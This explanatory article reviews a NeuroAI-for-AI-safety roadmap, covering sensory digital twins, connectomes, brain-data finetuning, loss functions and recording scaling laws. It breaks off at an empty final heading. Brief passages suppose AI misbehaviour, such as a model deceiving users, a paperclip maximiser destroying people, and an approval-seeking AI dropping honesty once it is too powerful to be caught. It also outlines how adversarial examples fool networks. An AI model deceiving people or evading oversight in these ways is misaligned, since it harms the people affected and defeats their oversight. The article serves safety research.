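# Patrick Mineault's assessment of which NeuroAI approaches matter most for AI safety

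## What the roadmap is and how it judges proposals

NeuroAI is research that joins neuroscience and artificial intelligence. Engineers take ideas from the brain when they design software, and neuroscientists use artificial neural networks as models of the brain. Much of this work has aimed to make AI systems more capable. But in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap of about a hundred pages released in November 2024 and revised in April 2025, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault and his co-authors asked which kinds of brain research might make AI systems safer, and what each kind would need to work.

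They look to the brain because humans are the only agents we know of with general intelligence, and people mostly cope with unfamiliar situations, explore the world safely, understand what others mean and cooperate. If the brain's structure and ways of learning produce those abilities, engineers might be able to copy some of them.

Mineault completed a PhD in neuroscience at McGill University in 2014, with a thesis on the visual cortex. He then worked as a data scientist at Google and on a brain-computer interface for typing by thought at Facebook (now Meta). After a period at Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, he joined the Amaranth Foundation in 2024. The Foresight Institute's *Patrick Mineault* page lists him as Amaranth's NeuroAI Lead. Amaranth, a philanthropic organisation that funds research on longevity and neuroscience, published the roadmap and could also fund the work the roadmap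 recommends.

Mineault is the first author, but the team made the judgements jointly. In December 2024 they posted a summary on LessWrong, a web forum where much of AI safety is discussed. It lists fourteen authors, with an asterisk (the usual sign of equal contribution) beside Mineault, Niccolò Zanichelli and Joanne Peng. The team was writing for neuroscientists and for people who fund AI safety, two groups that read little of the same material. They had not expected to write a hundred pages, and found that much of the relevant research was spread across separate communities.

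### Three meanings of "safe"

The authors borrowed a framework from 2018, by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, which divides safety into robustness, specification and assurance.

Robustness is an AI system's ability to respond safely to unexpected or hostile inputs. The roadmap shows a picture of a chihuahua with a few pixel values changed, too slightly for a person to notice, which an image-recognition network confidently labels as a microwave. An attacker has to craft an input like that, but other unexpected inputs occur naturally. For example, a network can mistake a cow on sand for a camel because it has learned to rely on the background.

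Specification means getting an AI system to do what people mean, not just what they say. The standard example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligent machine told to make as many paperclips as possible. It follows the order by breaking down everything within reach, including people, for raw material, which nobody wanted but the order didn't rule out.

Assurance means being able to verify that an AI system works as intended. When a language model gives a false answer, it may lack the knowledge, be repeating an error from its training text, or be deceiving the user. The answer looks the same in each case, but an engineer who could read the model's internal activity might be able to identify the cause.

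### The eight proposals

The table gives the proposals in the order of the revised roadmap. Its last column condenses the safety case in each chapter.

| Proposal | What researchers would do | Safety benefit in view |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer sensory systems | Train networks to predict how animals' neurons respond to sights and sounds, then study how brains perceive so reliably | Robustness to hostile and unfamiliar inputs |
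| Build embodied digital twins | Model a whole animal, and eventually a person, from recordings of brain activity and behaviour | Safe exploration and human-like generalisation |
| Build biophysically detailed models | Simulate a brain from its wiring and the properties of its cells | Human-like values, and failures that people can recognise |
| Develop better cognitive architectures | Build modular models of human thought from large sets of behavioural data | Specification, robustness and assurance together |
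| Use brain data to finetune AI | Train existing models further so that their inner workings resemble human ones | Closer agreement with human judgement, and robustness |
| Build an evolutionary curriculum | Train agents on tasks in roughly the order in which animals evolved the skills | Fewer errors that no animal would make, and better balance between goals |
| Infer the brain's loss functions | Work out what the brain optimises and what it finds rewarding | Goals compatible with human ones (specification) |
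| Use neuroscience methods for interpretability | Apply tools made for studying neurons to artificial networks | Auditing and correcting models (assurance) |

A loss function (seventh row) is the quantity a network is trained to minimize, so it formally defines the network's purpose.

The first three rows are easy to confuse because they all involve a computer model of a brain. A sensory digital twin is a neural network that learns a mapping from stimuli to neural responses, written as f(i(t)) → s(t), where i(t) is what the animal sees or hears at time t and s(t) is the activity of its neurons. An embodied digital twin must also model the movements that the brain's activity produces, how those movements change the surroundings, and the new sensations that result. Both are top-down models fitted to recordings. A biophysically detailed model is built from the bottom up, using a connectome (a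 map of the connections between neurons) and measurements of how individual cells behave, in the hope that realistic activity will emerge.

The LessWrong summary lists only seven of the eight proposals, leaving out the evolutionary curriculum. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, contributed that chapter to the roadmap, and the summary does not list him as an author either. The chapter was most likely added in the April 2025 revision, which would mean the eight proposals did not all go through the same process at the same time.

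### Four steps of evaluation

The authors are supposed to specify each proposal, then evaluate its likely impact on safety, then its feasibility, and finally recommend what to do next.

Specifying the proposals took real work, because many of them existed only in white papers, blog posts and short talks. For example, the roadmap made embodied digital twins much easier to evaluate by defining the idea more precisely than "simulate an animal". It started with a definition from Bostrom and Anders Sandberg's work on whole-brain emulation, in which a successful simulation takes the state of brain and body at one moment, x(T₀), and predicts the state x(t) at every later time to within some margin of error ε. The roadmap explains that this test is too strict on its own, because brains and bodies may be chaotic in the way that weather is, so that even a very good model drifts away from the real animal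 after a while. Over longer periods it asks for something closer to a climate forecast, in which the virtual animal behaves in the ways that real ones do without matching any particular animal minute by minute. One form of this is the embodied Turing test, which a virtual animal passes if a judge cannot tell it from its living counterpart.

In the impact step, Mineault and his colleagues favour approaches that help safety without drastically raising capability, other things equal. They do so because NeuroAI researchers have mostly tried to give machines better reasoning, agency and flexibility, and a more capable system with unsolved safety problems may be worse than a less capable one. They see improving safety without a large jump in capability as a niche that NeuroAI could fill.

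The preference is sensible, but the chapters follow it unevenly. The chapter on cognitive architectures proposes systems that are both safer and more capable than today's, and Zador likewise presents the evolutionary curriculum as a route to capable autonomous agents. Neither chapter compares the gain in safety with the gain in capability. Robustness makes the two hard to separate anyway, because a robot that copes well with unfamiliar surroundings is both safer and more useful there.

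At the same step, the authors also point out that large-scale neuroscience would help patients and basic science even if it did little for AI, which they call a "default good" scenario. This is a fair argument for a funder, but it is less useful for choosing among the proposals, because it applies to nearly every one that involves collecting brain data.

To judge feasibility, the authors ask what tasks, recording equipment, brain areas, animal species and quantities of data a proposal would require, and whether those are within reach. The measure varies by chapter. For sensory digital twins, it is the hours of recording needed before a model accounts for 80% of the explainable variance in neurons' responses, meaning the part not due to noise. For connectomes, it is largely money and the human labour of checking a computer's tracing of each neuron. For finetuning on brain data, it is bits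 per second, because watching what people do or asking them is much cheaper than scanning their brains. Time matters throughout. The authors agree with the common criticism that neuroscience has moved too slowly to affect AI, and a technique that arrives after the systems it was meant for has little value as a safety measure.

Each chapter ends with its recommendations, a list of missing datasets, tools and comparisons.

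The roadmap gives no scores or numbered ranking. Hours, dollars and bits per second have no common unit, and the authors did not try to create one. They ordered the chapters from the most concrete, engineering-driven proposals to the more conceptual ones, so a proposal's position does not reflect its merit. Readers have to infer which approaches the authors think matter most from the evaluations and recommendations.

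That reading should also take into account who wrote each chapter. Six of the co-authors wrote the chapter on cognitive architectures and refer in it to "our proposal". Zador's chapter has an "Evaluation" section like the others, but it mainly contains a plan for testing the systems he hopes to build and the results he expects. In the chapter on sensory systems, by contrast, the authors ran their own simulations and reported that a standard engineering method did better than the brain-inspired one. Confident claims in that chapter deserve rather more weight because its authors looked for evidence against the approach.

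### How closely to copy the brain

The proposals also differ in the level of detail at which they treat the brain. To describe this difference, the roadmap uses the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for explaining an information-processing system. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures it uses, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry them out. Marr's example was a cash register. It computes sums by a procedure such as adding digits from the right and carrying, and it may perform that procedure with metal wheels or electronic circuits. Someone can understand the wheels in detail without recognizing that the machine is adding.

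Biophysically detailed models are at the implementation level. Inferring the brain's loss functions belongs mostly to the computational level, since a loss function describes a goal but not the mechanism for reaching it. Work on cognitive architectures also starts at the computational level but extends to the algorithmic level, because its proponents ask how a mind with limited time and computing power could best solve a problem. Sensory digital twins and finetuning on brain data are at the algorithmic level because they deal mainly with representations. Embodied digital twins are close to this level, since they aim to reproduce neural activity and behaviour without reproducing every circuit. The methods in the interpretability chapter range from single neurons to whole populations and do not belong to one level.

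Zador's proposal fits the scheme least well, because he wants to copy the history that produced the brain, which is not one of Marr's levels. He compares AI researchers to alien archaeologists who find a car and want to build one. They could build something else that moves people about, or copy the car part by part and risk making the tyres out of steel because they didn't realise that tyres had to be elastic. Zador would have them study how the first simple cars developed into modern ones.

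Mineault and his colleagues want work at all the levels to proceed in parallel, with findings at each level constraining the others. A full simulation at the level of implementation is probably many years away and would waste a great deal of computing power. Working only at the higher levels might produce a model that leaves out details that make the brain robust, because nobody yet knows which details those are. This is a reasonable scientific strategy, but it is less helpful to a funder who can afford only two of the eight proposals.

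### Whether humans are a safe model

The authors acknowledge that a faithful copy of a human brain would have bad human traits along with the good ones. Humans wage war, reason with systematic biases, favour those close to them and often fail to cooperate with anyone else. Copying an admirable person, such as Gandhi, would not obviously help, and the authors note that high intelligence has never guaranteed good conduct. Small errors in the physical details or different experiences might also make a copy behave differently from the original, much as identical twins can lead very different lives.

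They reply that engineers should copy selected properties and leave the rest. Their candidates are the robustness of human perception, the capacity to cooperate, and theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people believe and want). They add that some ways of imitating the brain could increase the risk, so engineers must base the choice of what to copy on a stated safety goal and on evidence.

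This works best for perception, because a network can see as reliably as a person without acquiring a person's ambitions. It works much less well for a detailed simulation of an entire human brain, which aims to reproduce everything and let the mind emerge. The authors admit that human motives are mixed and include aggression and the pursuit of power. For whole-brain simulations, they settle for a weaker standard, requiring only that such a system be safer than the other routes to general AI. How demanding that standard is depends on how dangerous those routes turn out to be.

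Selection would matter most in the search for the brain's loss functions. If researchers could write down what the brain finds rewarding, they could in principle keep the drives behind care and cooperation and discard the drive for dominance. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose work the roadmap summarises, has similarly proposed finding the innate circuits that underlie human social and moral intuitions, editing them, and installing the result in an AI system. But neuroscientists understand some drives far better than others. They know a fair amount about how the brain rewards eating, partly because drug developers want to treat obesity. The roadmap lists affection, parental care and the social instincts, which an engineer would most want to keep, among the poorly understood drives.

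## Which approaches the roadmap favours, and why

By Mineault and colleagues' evaluations, no proposal would clearly do a great deal for safety and also work soon. They expect modest gains from the work they consider feasible, and the approaches that might change the most depend on data and tools that don't exist yet. The chapters on cognitive architectures and the evolutionary curriculum are more hopeful, but the people who wrote them want to build those systems.

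### Sensory digital twins and robustness

Researchers call inputs like the altered chihuahua picture adversarial examples. Attackers do best when they can inspect a network's internals, but they can also succeed by submitting slightly different pictures and watching how the answers change. Researchers have found similar weaknesses in language models and in KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human.

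Mineault and colleagues draw on an explanation that Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 for why tiny changes to a picture can fool a network. Some of the features a network learns stay informative when a picture changes a little, while others predict the right label just as well in the training pictures but become useless after a tiny change. Fragile features far outnumber durable ones, and ordinary training rewards accuracy on familiar pictures, so networks come to rely on the fragile ones too. Animals had to recognise food and predators in all conditions, so evolution favoured those whose senses used durable features.

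The standard defence is adversarial training, in which engineers produce adversarial examples and train the network to answer them correctly. It was the most successful defence when the roadmap came out, but the most robust networks for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, had taken about as much computing power to train as GPT-3.5, and people still did better. By one projection, reaching human level on ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection, would take orders of magnitude more computing power than GPT-4.

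Brain data might make networks robust with fewer resources. Several teams had already trained image classifiers to match recordings from animals' visual areas while learning to name objects. One team used data from 8,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice and raised accuracy on noisy pictures by 22.5%. Another used only 188 macaque neurons and raised accuracy under a very small adversarial attack by 20.9%. But most of these studies compared the brain-trained network with an undefended one, so they don't show whether brain data works better than adversarial training.

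The authors tested this with simulations in which an artificial network, the "teacher", stood in for the brain. They made the teacher robust through adversarial training and could collect unlimited noise-free data from it, which no laboratory can do with an animal. They used MNIST-1D, a set of computer-generated digits that each consist of 40 numbers. The teacher had three layers, and they trained it against attacks that could shift each of the 40 numbers by up to 0.3.

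They then trained "student" networks with the same design. Some students learned only from the teacher's labels. Others also had to organise information internally as the teacher did. For each layer, the authors measured how similarly the teacher responded to every pair of inputs, and penalised the student when its own pattern of similarities differed. They used only clean examples for this comparison. The quantity to minimise was

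L = (1 − β)L_CLASS + βL_RSA

where L_CLASS measures disagreement with the teacher's answers, L_RSA measures the mismatch in similarities, and β sets the balance. (The authors report values of β up to 300. The formula as printed can't be quite what they used, since any β above 1 would reward wrong answers.) Every student trained for 256 rounds of 5,000 examples, while the number of distinct examples varied from 5,000 to 640,000.

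With the smallest dataset, students trained only on labels were right 45% of the time under an attack that could shift each number by 0.16. Matching the teacher's internal similarities raised this to 62%, but adversarial training raised it to 68%. Combining the two improved on adversarial training alone by at most one percentage point, which engineers could also gain by roughly doubling the computing power.

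When the exercise was repeated on CIFAR-10 with added noise equal to 5% or 10% of the size of the teacher's signals, the benefit of matching the teacher shrank and then disappeared as the noise rose. This is a serious problem for brain data, because recordings from real neurons are noisy. It is also a reason to build sensory digital twins, since a good twin predicts a neuron's response without the noise, and engineers could train on those predictions instead of the raw recordings.

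The simulations favoured brain data in some ways, because the student had the same design as the teacher and the authors could read all of the teacher's activity. In another way, they put it at a disadvantage. The teacher's robustness came from adversarial training, so its students were unlikely to do much better than that method, whereas a brain might. But Chong Guo and colleagues argued in a 2022 paper, which the roadmap cites only in passing, that networks with adversarial training may already be as robust as the corresponding neurons in the brain.

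Mineault and his colleagues conclude that the path for neural data to directly make AI more robust is "rather narrow". They are more optimistic that understanding how the brain achieves robustness could inspire new algorithms. They would next record how neurons respond to adversarial images, because existing studies had mostly used clean ones.

### Simulated brains and bodies

Participants at a 2023 workshop on neurotechnology and AI alignment judged simulating a whole human brain to be potentially the most impactful of the neuroscience approaches and also the least feasible. Bostrom had given three reasons to expect such a simulation to be safer than other forms of general AI: people would understand it, it would share human motives, and it would need so much scanning equipment that everyone could see it coming. Mineault and colleagues find a weakness in each. People may struggle to understand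 a mind that runs much faster than theirs, human motives include aggression, and a rough simulation could speed up work on the next one.

Volunteers and experts spent about 33 person-years checking the connectome of an adult fruit fly. With established methods, a mouse would take 300,000 to a million person-years, and extrapolating to a human brain gives a total cost of $20 trillion to $59 trillion. The authors hope that molecular barcodes, which would let a light microscope tell neurons apart, can remove most of the checking. In that case, they think a human connectome could cost less than $1 billion and take less than ten years. One co-author, Andrew Payne, works at E11 Bio, a non-profit that builds brain-mapping tools.

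Even a complete connectome would leave out much of what a simulation needs, including the strength of many connections and the rules for how they change during learning. Computing power is another constraint. Detailed models of 30,000 to 50,000 neurons need about 500 processor-core hours to simulate one second of activity, and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Simplified neurons need much less computing power, and a model of the whole fly brain built from them reproduced feeding and grooming behaviour.

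The authors present embodied digital twins as a more practical alternative and expect considerable progress within a few years. One team trained a network to move a simulated rat's body in imitation of real rats, and the network's internal activity came to resemble activity in the rats' motor circuits. The safety benefit is much less certain. It depends on the idea that only a small share of possible intelligent systems are safe, and that using brain data and a body would guide training towards them. Training might instead produce behaviour that is faithfully human and still dangerous. The authors say the idea needs careful examination.

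### Learning from people and from evolution

Finetuning on human data has worked best for vision. When researchers trained image models on people's judgements of which pictures are most alike, the models performed better on unfamiliar images. But those judgements are behavioural data, which is cheap to collect, and finetuning on brain recordings has produced less. One team finetuned speech models on brain scans of people listening to stories, and the models became better at tasks that depend on meaning. Another team finetuned language models on scans of people making moral decisions and found no benefit, perhaps because it had too little data. Mineault and colleagues had not yet seen a clear demonstration directly relevant to safety.

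They also compared how quickly each source provides information. Speech carries about 39 bits per second, and one estimate puts many other kinds of behaviour at about 10. In their survey of brain-computer interfaces, the best results were about 7 bits per second from functional MRI scans and about 13 from implanted electrodes. Brain data is therefore most likely to be worth collecting when people can't express the relevant information by speaking or acting.

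The cognitive architectures chapter proposes three linked models. One would predict what people do in many tasks, another would write programs that explain the behaviour, and a third would learn to reason efficiently with those programs. Engineers could inspect each part separately, and the whole would serve as a formal description of human-like intelligence. Building it would require very large behavioural datasets, a lot of computing power and a new programming language. The chapter describes this as "within reach of today's technology" and presents it as reassuring that the risks are mostly independent of one another. However, all three requirements have to be met. If each had a 70% chance, the whole project would have about a one-in-three chance.

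Zador supports the evolutionary curriculum with some arithmetic. Suppose that finding the right design takes 20 yes-or-no choices. An exhaustive search would cover 2²⁰ possibilities, or about a million. Four waypoints would divide the search into five stages of four choices each, leaving at most 5 × 2⁴ = 80 possibilities. But this assumes that somebody already knows the right waypoints and can tell when an agent has reached one. Zador acknowledges that researchers still have to design and validate the sequence of tasks, so his forecast of safer agents remains untested.

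To search for the brain's loss functions, researchers train networks on various tasks and see which network best predicts brain recordings, hoping that its loss function resembles the brain's. The difficulty here is that networks trained with quite different loss functions can predict the recordings equally well. A network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting the brain activity of people listening to English podcasts, although the listeners spoke only English. On Brain-Score, a public leaderboard for such comparisons, results for vision models had barely changed in six years. The authors call the approach "promising yet challenging", which seems too favourable because the method can't yet distinguish between candidate loss functions.

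### Interpretability

Neuroscientists have spent decades working out what individual neurons and groups of neurons do, and AI researchers have already copied many of their techniques. In one well-known project, researchers found units in an image network that responded to curves. They plotted how strongly each unit responded to curves at different angles, much as neuroscientists had done with cells in the visual cortex. They then wrote a small circuit by hand that behaved the same way.

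AI researchers, like neuroscientists before them, have also moved from studying single units to studying whole populations. Most units in a language model respond to several unrelated concepts, so studying them one at a time explains little. Researchers now use sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into simpler features and resemble a method neuroscientists developed in the 1990s. To check that a feature means what they think, they can strengthen it and see how the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and its model Claude kept bringing conversations back to the bridge.

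AI researchers often don't need the neuroscience techniques they haven't adopted. Neuroscientists put much of their effort into extracting a signal from noisy recordings of a small fraction of a brain, whereas AI researchers can read every value in a network exactly. Some of the most powerful neuroscience methods are for systems whose activity feeds back on itself over time, and they don't transfer easily to transformers, the design behind most language models. Mineault and colleagues therefore suspect that AI researchers have already adopted many of the useful ideas and will keep developing their own methods without help from neuroscience.

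Mineault and his coauthors see more room for AI interpretability to influence neuroscience than the reverse. A researcher can delete or edit any part of an artificial network within minutes, while the equivalent experiment on an animal is slow or impossible. If neuroscientists had a good digital twin of a brain area, they could apply interpretability methods to it and then test the most interesting results in animals. This would help neuroscience first and AI safety only later, if at all. The verdict applies only to what neuroscience can add to interpretability, which the coauthors still regard as important for safety.

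### The verdicts side by side

In the table, quotation marks show the roadmap's own words, and an asterisk marks quotations written by the proposal's supporters. The other verdicts and the choice of a main obstacle for each proposal are inferred from the evaluations.

| Proposal | Main obstacle | Value for safety | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory digital twins | Adversarial training works better so far | "rather narrow" direct path | "likely feasible with current technology in model species" |
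| Embodied digital twins | Unclear whether brain data leads to safe behaviour | "hinges on assumptions that are difficult to evaluate" | "considerable progress" expected soon |
| Biophysically detailed models | Cost of connectomes, and missing data on cells and learning | Potentially very high (inferred) | "likely to be many years out" |
| Cognitive architectures | Needs huge datasets and a new programming language | "potential payoff is significant"* | "within reach of today's technology"* |
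| Finetuning on brain data | Behavioural data is cheaper | Unproven (inferred) | Small trials possible now (inferred) |
| Evolutionary curriculum | No validated sequence of tasks | "robust path to safe and capable autonomous AI systems"* | Unknown (inferred) |
| The brain's loss functions | Tests can't tell the candidates apart | High if it works (inferred) | Low for now (inferred) |
| Interpretability | AI researchers already use many of the methods | Small extra gain from neuroscience (inferred) | High (inferred) |

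### The case for doing everything at once

The roadmap says that some of the most impactful approaches are infeasible today because the data and tools are lacking. It recommends work at every level of detail, rather than only on the few proposals that are ready, because nobody knows which details matter.

They also expect progress on one proposal to help with others. In their LessWrong summary, they suggest that better recordings would lead to more detailed digital twins, which could inform better cognitive architectures. They think there may be little time before AI transforms society, which makes it risky to try the approaches one after another. In The Transmitter, Mineault calls pursuing them together an "all-of-the-above approach toward ambitious neuroscience", and describes it as building tools and datasets.

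If several proposals need the same recordings, a funder can pay for the recordings without deciding which proposal is best, so the argument gives a reason to put shared data and tools first. It is a weak guide to choosing among the eight proposals, because it leaves open what result would justify dropping one. The appeal to urgency also weakens the case for breadth, since a funder who expects powerful AI soon has less reason to pay for a simulation that is many years away. The authors partly accept this, since their main list of large projects covers only the next seven years and doesn't include simulating a human brain.

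### Byrnes's narrower priority

Steven Byrnes would concentrate on the brain's reward systems, especially the ones behind social instincts. He expects future general AI to work somewhat like a brain, with a large system that learns and a reward function that determines what it learns to want. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he calls the choice of reward function "by far our most important intervention point". Programmers can write the reward function however they like, whereas what the system learns afterwards is vast and unlabelled.

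Byrnes divides the human brain in the same way. The cortex and several other regions, about 96% of the brain by his estimate, learn almost everything during a person's life. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain innate circuits that supply rewards. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he argues that even compassion and a sense of justice ultimately come from those circuits, just as hunger does. If programmers gave MuZero, a game-playing AI, a reward of zero whatever it did, it would act at random forever and never develop a concern for justice. Researchers have also found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability, and others that control aggression.

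He doesn't expect interpretability to make this work unnecessary. A brain-like AI might have millions of learned concepts, which would keep changing as it ran. A company that kept pausing its system to inspect them could lose out to a less careful competitor.

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay that largely sides with Byrnes, describes his explanation of how a fixed circuit could respond to something as modern as embarrassment in front of a respected scientist. He proposes that parts of the learning system, which he calls Thought Assessors, learn to predict what the innate circuits are about to do. A baby laughs when tickled because the situation is slightly alarming but safe. Over the years, the relevant Thought Assessor learns to recognise the same mixture of mild alarm and safety in more abstract situations, such as jokes, and can trigger the same response.

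Among the human social drives, Byrnes would consider keeping the rewards people get from a friend's happiness and from a friend's approval. He would omit the pleasure people take in an enemy's suffering and the urge to provoke enemies. He warns that an AI with sympathy alone might keep everyone permanently drugged because that maximises pleasure. A desire for approval could add honesty and respect for people's wishes, but it might stop working once an AI was too powerful to worry about getting caught. The AI might also fail to count humans among those who deserve sympathy.

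The biological evidence is encouraging but incomplete. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate number of its cell types, as one would expect if evolution had built many specialised instincts there. But nobody has worked out in detail how the human social circuits work. The priority also depends on Byrnes's forecast about AI. The Asterisk essay concedes that his model of the brain has little to offer AI safety if large language models are enough to reach general intelligence.

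Mineault and colleagues call Byrnes's programme a valuable synthesis, but they don't evaluate it separately because it overlaps with other proposals. This leaves out his most distinctive claim, that research should start with the hypothalamus and brainstem. Their chapter on loss functions puts the study of ancient drives last among six opportunities, and the only brain region they name for large-scale reconstruction is the mouse cortex, which in Byrnes's account mostly learns from scratch. Both programmes need much better maps of the brain. The Asterisk essay estimates that testing Byrnes's ideas properly would take several very large mapping projects and more than a few years.

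## The case for large-scale brain data and open tools

Most of the eight proposals need brain data that nobody has yet collected, so Mineault and colleagues treat data and tools as a shared bottleneck. The argument doesn't apply to every proposal, since the chapter on cognitive architectures relies mainly on behavioural data, and interpretability researchers can work without any brain recordings.

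They say neuroscience has more data than ever but is still "fundamentally data-poor". By their count, public archives hold about 100,000 hours of neural recordings. The most plentiful kind comes from electrodes implanted in people's brains to monitor epilepsy. For single neurons in animals, the total is about 3.3 million neuron-hours (a neuron-hour is one neuron recorded for one hour). In the main archive for such data, ten datasets account for more than 94% of the neuron-hours, and only one comes from macaques. Many models trained on one type of recording already use much of the public data, so their builders can't improve them much by downloading more.

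### How much recording a digital twin needs

Sensory digital twins are the proposal for which the authors worked out the data requirement in most detail. They gathered results from ten studies in which researchers trained networks to predict how neurons in the visual areas of mice or macaques respond to pictures. They put all the scores on one scale, the fraction of explainable variance explained (FEVE), where 1 is a perfect score. Then they fitted a scaling law, a formula for how the score grows with recording time t:

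FEVE = σ(a log t + c)

Here a and c are fitted constants, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

If the curves are extended, reaching a score of 80% would take about 3 hours of recording from the primary visual cortex (V1) of macaques, 8 hours from mouse V1, and 26 hours from macaque V4, a later stage of visual processing. A session with Neuropixels, the thin silicon probes that many laboratories use, lasts at most three to four hours, so one session could be enough for macaque V1. V4 would probably need electrodes that stay in place, or a method such as calcium imaging that lets researchers combine recordings from several days.

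These are best-case figures. The studies used different pictures and processed their data differently, and they generally tested each model on pictures similar to the ones it had learned from. A twin that reaches 80% on ordinary photographs might do much worse on adversarial images, which matter more for safety.

An appendix derives the same S-shape from a simple case, in which a neuron's response is a weighted sum of M features plus noise with variance σ_N². After N observations, the expected score is

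FEVE ≈ N / (N + Mσ_N²)

The model explains half the variance when N equals Mσ_N². Reaching 80% takes four times as many observations as that, and 90% takes nine times as many. Noisier neurons and more complicated models raise the requirement in proportion. (One intermediate line of the printed derivation has a stray factor of M, but the final formula is right.)

Most twins have two parts, and their appetites for data differ. The core is a network that turns a picture into a set of features, which all the neurons share. Each neuron also has its own readout, a set of weights that combines those features into a predicted response. When the authors simulated a core that lacked some of the features a neuron responds to, no amount of extra recording made up for it. The score levelled off below 1, and learning slowed down as well. They describe this with two formulas:

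FEVE = R²_core × σ(a log t + b log R²_core + c)

R²_core = σ(a_core log(t × neurons) + c_core)

R²_core is the highest score that the core permits. Fitting the formulas to published data from mouse V1 gave a = 1.13 for the readout and a_core = 0.15 for the core. If the logarithms are natural, raising the readout's term from 50% to 80% takes about 3.4 times as much data, while raising the core's ceiling by the same amount takes about 10,000 times as much. Data from one study can't support an extrapolation that long, and a formula with five adjustable parameters will often fit well. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the main shortage is of data for training the core.

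Laboratories can reduce the recording they need from each animal by pooling data, because a model's shared core can learn from many animals at once. One team trained a core on eight mice and about 66,000 neurons. With 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse, it predicted that animal's neurons as well as a model trained only on 76 minutes from the new mouse. That saving of an hour is the most direct evidence in the roadmap for sharing data and models. Mineault and his coauthors tentatively conclude that with a good shared core, two to three hours of recording would be enough to model individual visual neurons in mice and macaques. They want laboratories to publish trained models in a standard format and report scaling laws consistently.

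They are less sure about humans. They suggest training a twin on macaque data and then adjusting it with non-invasive human data. They consider training directly on functional MRI less promising because each point in a scan averages over tens of thousands of neurons, and many different models can fit such data equally well.

### Recording capacity and AI computing power

To see how quickly better data might arrive, Mineault and his coauthors had a language model screen 44,000 neuroscience abstracts for advances in recording, and Mineault checked the extracted figures by hand. They added older databases and dropped papers that had recorded fewer neurons than ten earlier papers. From the remaining 151 papers, they estimated that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrophysiology, which picks up electrical activity, and every 1.6 years with imaging,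 mostly of neurons that glow when active.

The roadmap compares this with a doubling time of 6 to 10 months for AI computing power. That figure comes from a 2022 paper by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, published more than two years before the roadmap. The table shows how much growth each rate would produce over seven years, the period the roadmap uses for its large projects.

| Measure | Doubling time | Growth over seven years |
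|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded at once, electrophysiology | 5.2 years | about 2.5-fold |
| The same, at the rate the authors call feasible | 2 years | about 11-fold |
| Neurons recorded at once, imaging | 1.6 years | about 21-fold |
| AI computing power, slower estimate | 10 months | about 340-fold |
| AI computing power, faster estimate | 6 months | about 16,000-fold |

Neuroscientists don't have to match the growth of computing power, because a digital twin of macaque V1 needs the same few hours of recording however many chips AI companies buy. But if AI systems become dangerous within a few years, a 2.5-fold increase in recorded neurons won't transform what neuroscience can offer before then.

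The authors also don't expect anyone to record every neuron in a mammal's brain in time to help with AI safety. They hope a sample will be enough, since neurons tend to act together. In the worm *C. elegans*, they found about 30 reliable patterns of activity, or one for every ten neurons. In zebrafish, they found a few hundred, or fewer than one for every thousand neurons. Their estimates for mice range from about 10,000 to about a million, so it is very unclear how large a sample a good model of a mouse would need.

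In their LessWrong summary, Mineault and colleagues call the complaint that neuroscience is too slow "justified", but say conditions have changed. They credit much of the past decade's progress to the BRAIN Initiative, a large American research programme. Researchers can now record thousands of neurons at once, map circuits in fine detail and study complex behaviour at scale. Cheaper computing has also made virtual experiments practical.

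But the 5.2-year doubling time already includes most of that decade, so the reply depends on new funding to shorten it. Mineault and colleagues believe a doubling time of two years is "structurally feasible" for electrophysiology with enough funding and a concerted effort, but their recommendations don't include a plan or a cost for reaching it.

### Which projects need a dedicated organisation

The authors name five projects that would suit a coordinated effort within seven years:

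- Develop neural interfaces that carry much more data, including electrodes that stay in place and ultrasound imaging of brain activity, for animals and humans.
- Record brain activity on a large scale during rich, natural behaviour, partly by pooling data that many groups collect from people.
- Build detailed virtual animals that could attempt the embodied Turing test, and later extend their surroundings to simulate an evolutionary curriculum.
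- Reconstruct the circuits behind robust behaviour, and simulate the whole mouse cortex with simplified neurons.
- Train foundation models (large, general-purpose networks) on several kinds of neural data from many species.

They leave three other lines of work to ordinary academic research: using neural data to make AI more robust, improving interpretability tools, and creating benchmarks that test whether AI systems represent things as people do.

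The division shows how to organise the work and doesn't rank it. The five projects produce tools and data, while the other three produce knowledge. A few researchers can test a new training method in a university laboratory, but they can't easily build a new generation of implants or keep a recording programme running for years. For that, the authors suggest a national laboratory, a research non-profit, an ambitious start-up or a focused research organisation (a non-profit set up for a few years to build one scientific tool or dataset). Adam Marblestone, one of the roadmap's co-authors, had argued for focused research organisations in *Nature* in 2022 and works at Convergent Research, which helps to create them. Neither list includes cognitive architectures or the brain's loss functions, although better recordings would help with the loss functions.

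The big projects of the past decade offer some support for this way of working. Mineault's *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (August 2026) revisited a 2014 book of forecasts that many of the projects' leaders helped write. The Allen Institute in Seattle planned to use large teams to catalogue the brain's cell types and connections, and it delivered the datasets it promised. The Human Brain Project, a ten-year European programme that cost about a billion euros, planned large-scale simulations and achieved much less. Its founder, Henry Markram, lost the leadership in 2015, and the project partly shifted to building software and databases for other researchers.

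Mineault concludes that a detailed roadmap with a budget and an organisation behind it can generally achieve its goals. But the Human Brain Project had plenty of money and more than a hundred institutions, so funding and scale aren't enough. He blames the project's problems on its management, its leader's extravagant promises and, above all, its decision to simulate cellular details that nobody had measured and that it never intended to measure. The roadmap's closest equivalent is the simulation of the mouse cortex. It avoids part of the problem by using simplified neurons and reconstructing circuits first, but the rules by which connections change would still be largely missing.

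### Turning experiments into data

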